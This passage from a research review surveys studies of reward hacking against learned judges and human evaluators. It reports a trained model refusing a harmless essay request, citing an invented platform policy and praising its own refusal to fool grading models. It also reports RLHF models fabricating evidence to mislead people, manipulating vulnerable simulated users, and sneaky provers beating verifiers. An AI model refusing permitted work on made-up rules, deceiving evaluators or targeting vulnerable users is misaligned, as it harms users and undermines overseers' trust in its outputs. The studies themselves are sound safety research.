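But the success came from a trick. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a system trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. The system refused the request, claimed that a platform policy forbade it, made up that policy, and added a note praising its own refusal, even when the user only wanted a short essay about good habits. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high grades despite warnings in its instructions. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the system beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative writing tasks.

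The training judges resemble the courtroom judge who stops looking at outcomes. Retraining them on new grades from gpt-oss-120b would probably not have helped, because gpt-oss-120b also gave the refusals high grades. The judges would have been like a learner whose labels come from reviewers the sender has already persuaded.

Poor generalization could also explain the result. The judges had learned from answers by other models and may never have seen an invented policy. In the theory, a receiver trusts a signal because it has been reliable in the past. A refusal that cites a policy may have been reliable in this way, since the grading instructions valued harmlessness, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. One could check how many such refusals were in the judges' training data and what grades they received.

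A judge can be prepared by showing it attacks in advance. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), reward models were trained on adversarial examples before other systems were trained against them. Those systems drifted less from the original model, and another language model preferred their answers. The most heavily prepared reward model did worse than the unprepared one on ordinary test data but produced better systems. This supports Liu and colleagues' finding that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's quality. However, the evidence that the answers were better comes from a language model, and Liu and colleagues show that such a judge can be fooled.

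### Do people become worse judges?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training against a fixed reward also makes a system's mistakes harder for people to spot. In one task, the system chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Each system went through a single course of RLHF, with one of three rewards:

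- a reward model trained on human ratings of similar arguments
- a general reward model trained on choices that users of the website ChatbotArena made between pairs of answers
- for programs, whether they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Afterwards, 35 people judged the arguments and 10 students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program, and didn't know whether the output came from before or after training. The last column of the table covers only problems that the system got wrong both before and after training.

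| Reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| General reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The systems barely became more accurate. Wen and colleagues found that the trained systems made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they weren't making less effort.

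If these results hold, they show why a judge needs accurate labels as well as updates. The reward stayed fixed, so this is partly a case of a receiver that doesn't learn. But a judge that kept learning from the people in this study would have learned to treat most wrong answers about the passages as right.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the original paper's results, arguing that bugs in the code made the set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit. They say the bugs kept the system from learning to be right, so it could only learn to be persuasive. For the task with the general reward model, they fixed the bugs and used a newer model, and training then appeared to make the system much more accurate instead of more misleading. In the programming task, they found that about 35% of the prompts had been cut short.

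In the persuasion model, a system that sees only part of the passage is a sender who often doesn't know the state. Such a sender can't earn approval by being right, so its behavior is weak evidence of what a better-informed sender would do.

However, the critique reran only one of the three experiments, and Chandna and colleagues say their evidence isn't comprehensive. Wen and colleagues also trained systems on true correctness. Those systems became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the set-up left some room for learning to answer correctly. The results for the other two rewards are therefore uncertain rather than refuted.

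### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues criticize only feedback from paid annotators, which they distinguish from feedback from users. Williams and Carroll (2024) studied user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models with reinforcement learning to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

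Here the user's approval is both the verdict and the label, so the case resembles a judge whose labels the sender can influence. Targeting vulnerable users also makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable and an auditor picks 50 conversations at random, there is a 36% chance that none involve a vulnerable user. Even a larger sample would show high average quality unless the auditor sorted the conversations by type of user.

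The experiment shows that training can find such users if they exist. Because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how many real users would respond the same way, or whether they would stop approving after a bad experience.

### Debate in front of a fixed judge

Training against a fixed judge doesn't always make the judge less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained two copies of a model to argue for opposite answers to questions about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The researchers had trained it once on human verdicts about earlier debates, and never updated it on the new debaters' arguments.

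Over two rounds of training, the debaters became much better at winning, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. In a separate setup, a single "consultant" was trained to argue for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. The share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant rose from 36% to about half, but the judge's accuracy did not change noticeably.

The debaters' arguments also seem to have become more informative, since they quoted almost twice as much of the story after training. A different judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge did, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests they were learning to appeal to the particular judge they had trained against.

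Competition between senders could explain why the fixed judge held up, but hearing both sides may matter more than letting them answer each other. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with arguments from consultants who had never seen an opponent's case. The judge was right 68% of the time when it read one consultant's argument, 72% when they averaged its separate verdicts on two consultants arguing for opposite answers, and 75% when it read both arguments together. In debates it was right 77% of the time, so rebuttals added little. The earlier argument about two lawyers doesn't apply to this experiment either, because it assumed that each lawyer could concede.

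The training may also have been too short for the debaters to find the judge's weaknesses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the grades for systems trained against reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, which suggests the systems needed that long to discover the trick.

### Judges that learn during training

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment with a learning judge, and the one that relies on the judge most, since the system gets no other reward. The judge learns to tell a collection of good answers, called references, from the system's own answers. The system's reward is the probability that the judge assigns to its answer being a reference. The judge sees only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

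Three of the tasks have answers that can be checked exactly, but Bou and colleagues used the checks only to measure progress. In four-digit multiplication, the system became about as accurate as one trained directly on correctness. In a puzzle where it had to combine given numbers into a target value, the version with the largest judge overtook systems trained with the exact check. However, this took 4,000 steps, and Bou and colleagues trained that version for longer than those systems.

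In the experiments, larger judges and longer training both helped. At first a judge can rely on superficial differences between the two kinds of answer, such as length or formatting. Once the system has copied these features, the judge has to find deeper differences. Such a judge is similar to the adapting learner in the theory.

The labels are also safe from persuasion, because the developers always know whether an answer came from the collection. But a label records where the answer came from, not whether it is true. This difference doesn't matter in multiplication, where only one answer is right. A summary of a research grant, however, can look exactly like a real one without describing any real project. In another of their experiments, the system wrote such summaries from the grants' titles alone, and scientists found them harder to tell from real ones than summaries by leading language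 models.

In this method, a judge that makes more mistakes isn't necessarily doing badly. If the system's answers became identical to the references and the two were equally common, the judge's error rate would rise to 50%, and no other way of judging would do better.

Bou and colleagues skip the judge's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, though never for too long in a row. They do this because a judge that recognizes every one of the system's answers is well protected, but it gives them all nearly the same low score, so the system can't learn which are better. In the grant experiment, they also mix older answers into the judge's training so that, unlike a receiver who forgets old cases, it remembers the system's earlier strategies.

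### Helpful and sneaky provers

An earlier experiment at OpenAI shows more directly how retraining affects a judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school math problems in one of two roles. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and in the sneaky role it had to write incorrect solutions that did so. The labels for whether a solution was correct came from the known answers to the problems.

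Kirchner and colleagues trained the models over several rounds. In each round, they trained a new verifier from scratch on solutions from all earlier rounds, froze it, and trained the prover against it. The prover also started afresh each time, so any change between rounds came from the verifier's larger training set. They mainly measured how many training steps a sneaky prover needed to find incorrect solutions that scored as well as correct ones.

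That number rose over the rounds. Some attacks still worked against verifiers about a thousandth of the prover's size until the fifth round. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers ten times that size. The attacks included provers trained with different rewards from the one in the main training, so the verifiers had learned more than how to recognize a single opponent.

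The prover thus faces a fixed receiver within each round, but over the series of rounds the receiver resembles a learner who updates after long blocks. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable system will eventually break any fixed learned verifier. Kirchner and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they show that breaking the verifier can take a long time when it has been trained on enough earlier attacks.

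A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the sneaky prover could simulate the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, much as Lin and Chen's sender can work out the receiver's response in advance. They also say poorly chosen training settings might explain the result.

They repeated the experiment without roles or rewards for correctness, so the prover only had to convince the verifier. This setup is close to ordinary RLHF with a reward model that developers retrain between rounds. They ended each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Reaching that point usually took longer in later rounds, although one size of verifier became somewhat less robust.

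People benefited less clearly than the verifiers. With 45 seconds per solution, they became better at judging the helpful prover and worse at judging the sneaky one, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the sneaky results come from a pilot study with design flaws. If the labels had come from these people instead of the known answers, the verifier might have learned to accept the sneaky prover's mistakes.

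Writing for the verifier also made the helpful prover somewhat less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. The paper proves that, in an equilibrium where the verifier moves first, the translator stays faithful to the solution and the verifier accepts only correct solutions. Unlike in the standard persuasion model, the receiver commits here. Such a theorem describes where training should end up, but Kirchner and colleagues, who prove a similar one, note that neural networks are not guaranteed to get there.

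### Where a learning judge gets its labels

Other recent methods also update the judge during training, but with different labels. *Cooper* (2025) keeps training the reward model using fixed rules that are very reliable when they mark an answer as correct. The paper reports that this reduces exploitation of the reward model and improves the system's results. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes RL-Tango, which trains a verifier to judge individual steps of a solution, using only whether the final result is right. The survey reports that training the verifier together with the model that writes the solutions improved both the solutions and the verifier's ability to generalize.

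*Sci-CoE* (2026) relies much less on outside labels. After a lightly supervised first stage, one model learns to write and verify solutions at the same time, without knowing the correct answers. The paper argues that the two skills reinforce each other. The danger is that the solver and verifier come to share a mistake, producing bad labels that nothing outside the pair corrects. The paper adds a reward based on the geometry of the verifier's methods and argues that training needs it.

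A method called RARO also uses one model for both jobs but, like Bou and colleagues' method, gives it reference answers to compare with. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) says RARO achieves strong results without a checker for the task. Bou and colleagues note that its reported accuracy is still below that of systems trained with exact checks.

### What the results imply about regret

These studies report error rates, scores and numbers of training steps, but not regret or swap regret. None of them tests a sender that deliberately builds up a signal's reputation to exploit it later.

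We can calculate the evaluators' minimum regret for one of Wen and colleagues' results. After the AI system was trained with the ratings of arguments, evaluators gave the wrong verdict on 58.5% of questions. At least one of two fixed strategies, always approving or always rejecting, would have been wrong on no more than half of the questions, so their regret was at least 0.085 per question. Reversing every verdict would have been wrong on only 41.5%, so their swap regret was at least 0.17. But these figures describe the combined verdicts of many people, not one person learning over a long period, and the criticisms of the set-up could affect them too.

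Bou and colleagues measure the judge's accuracy on each new batch before it learns from that batch, which already provides much of the data needed to calculate regret. If half of the answers are references, always giving the same verdict would be right half of the time, so a judge that is right more often has negative regret. Because there are only two verdicts, such a judge has no swap regret either, if we treat all answers as one signal.

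However, the system's reward is a probability, so looking at the judge's verdicts isn't enough. If the judge's probabilities are calibrated, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are references and 20% come from the system, while at 0.2 the shares are reversed. The system's answers are therefore more common at low scores, so their average score can't exceed 0.5. If the average stayed above 0.5, the system would be earning more than an informed judge would give it.
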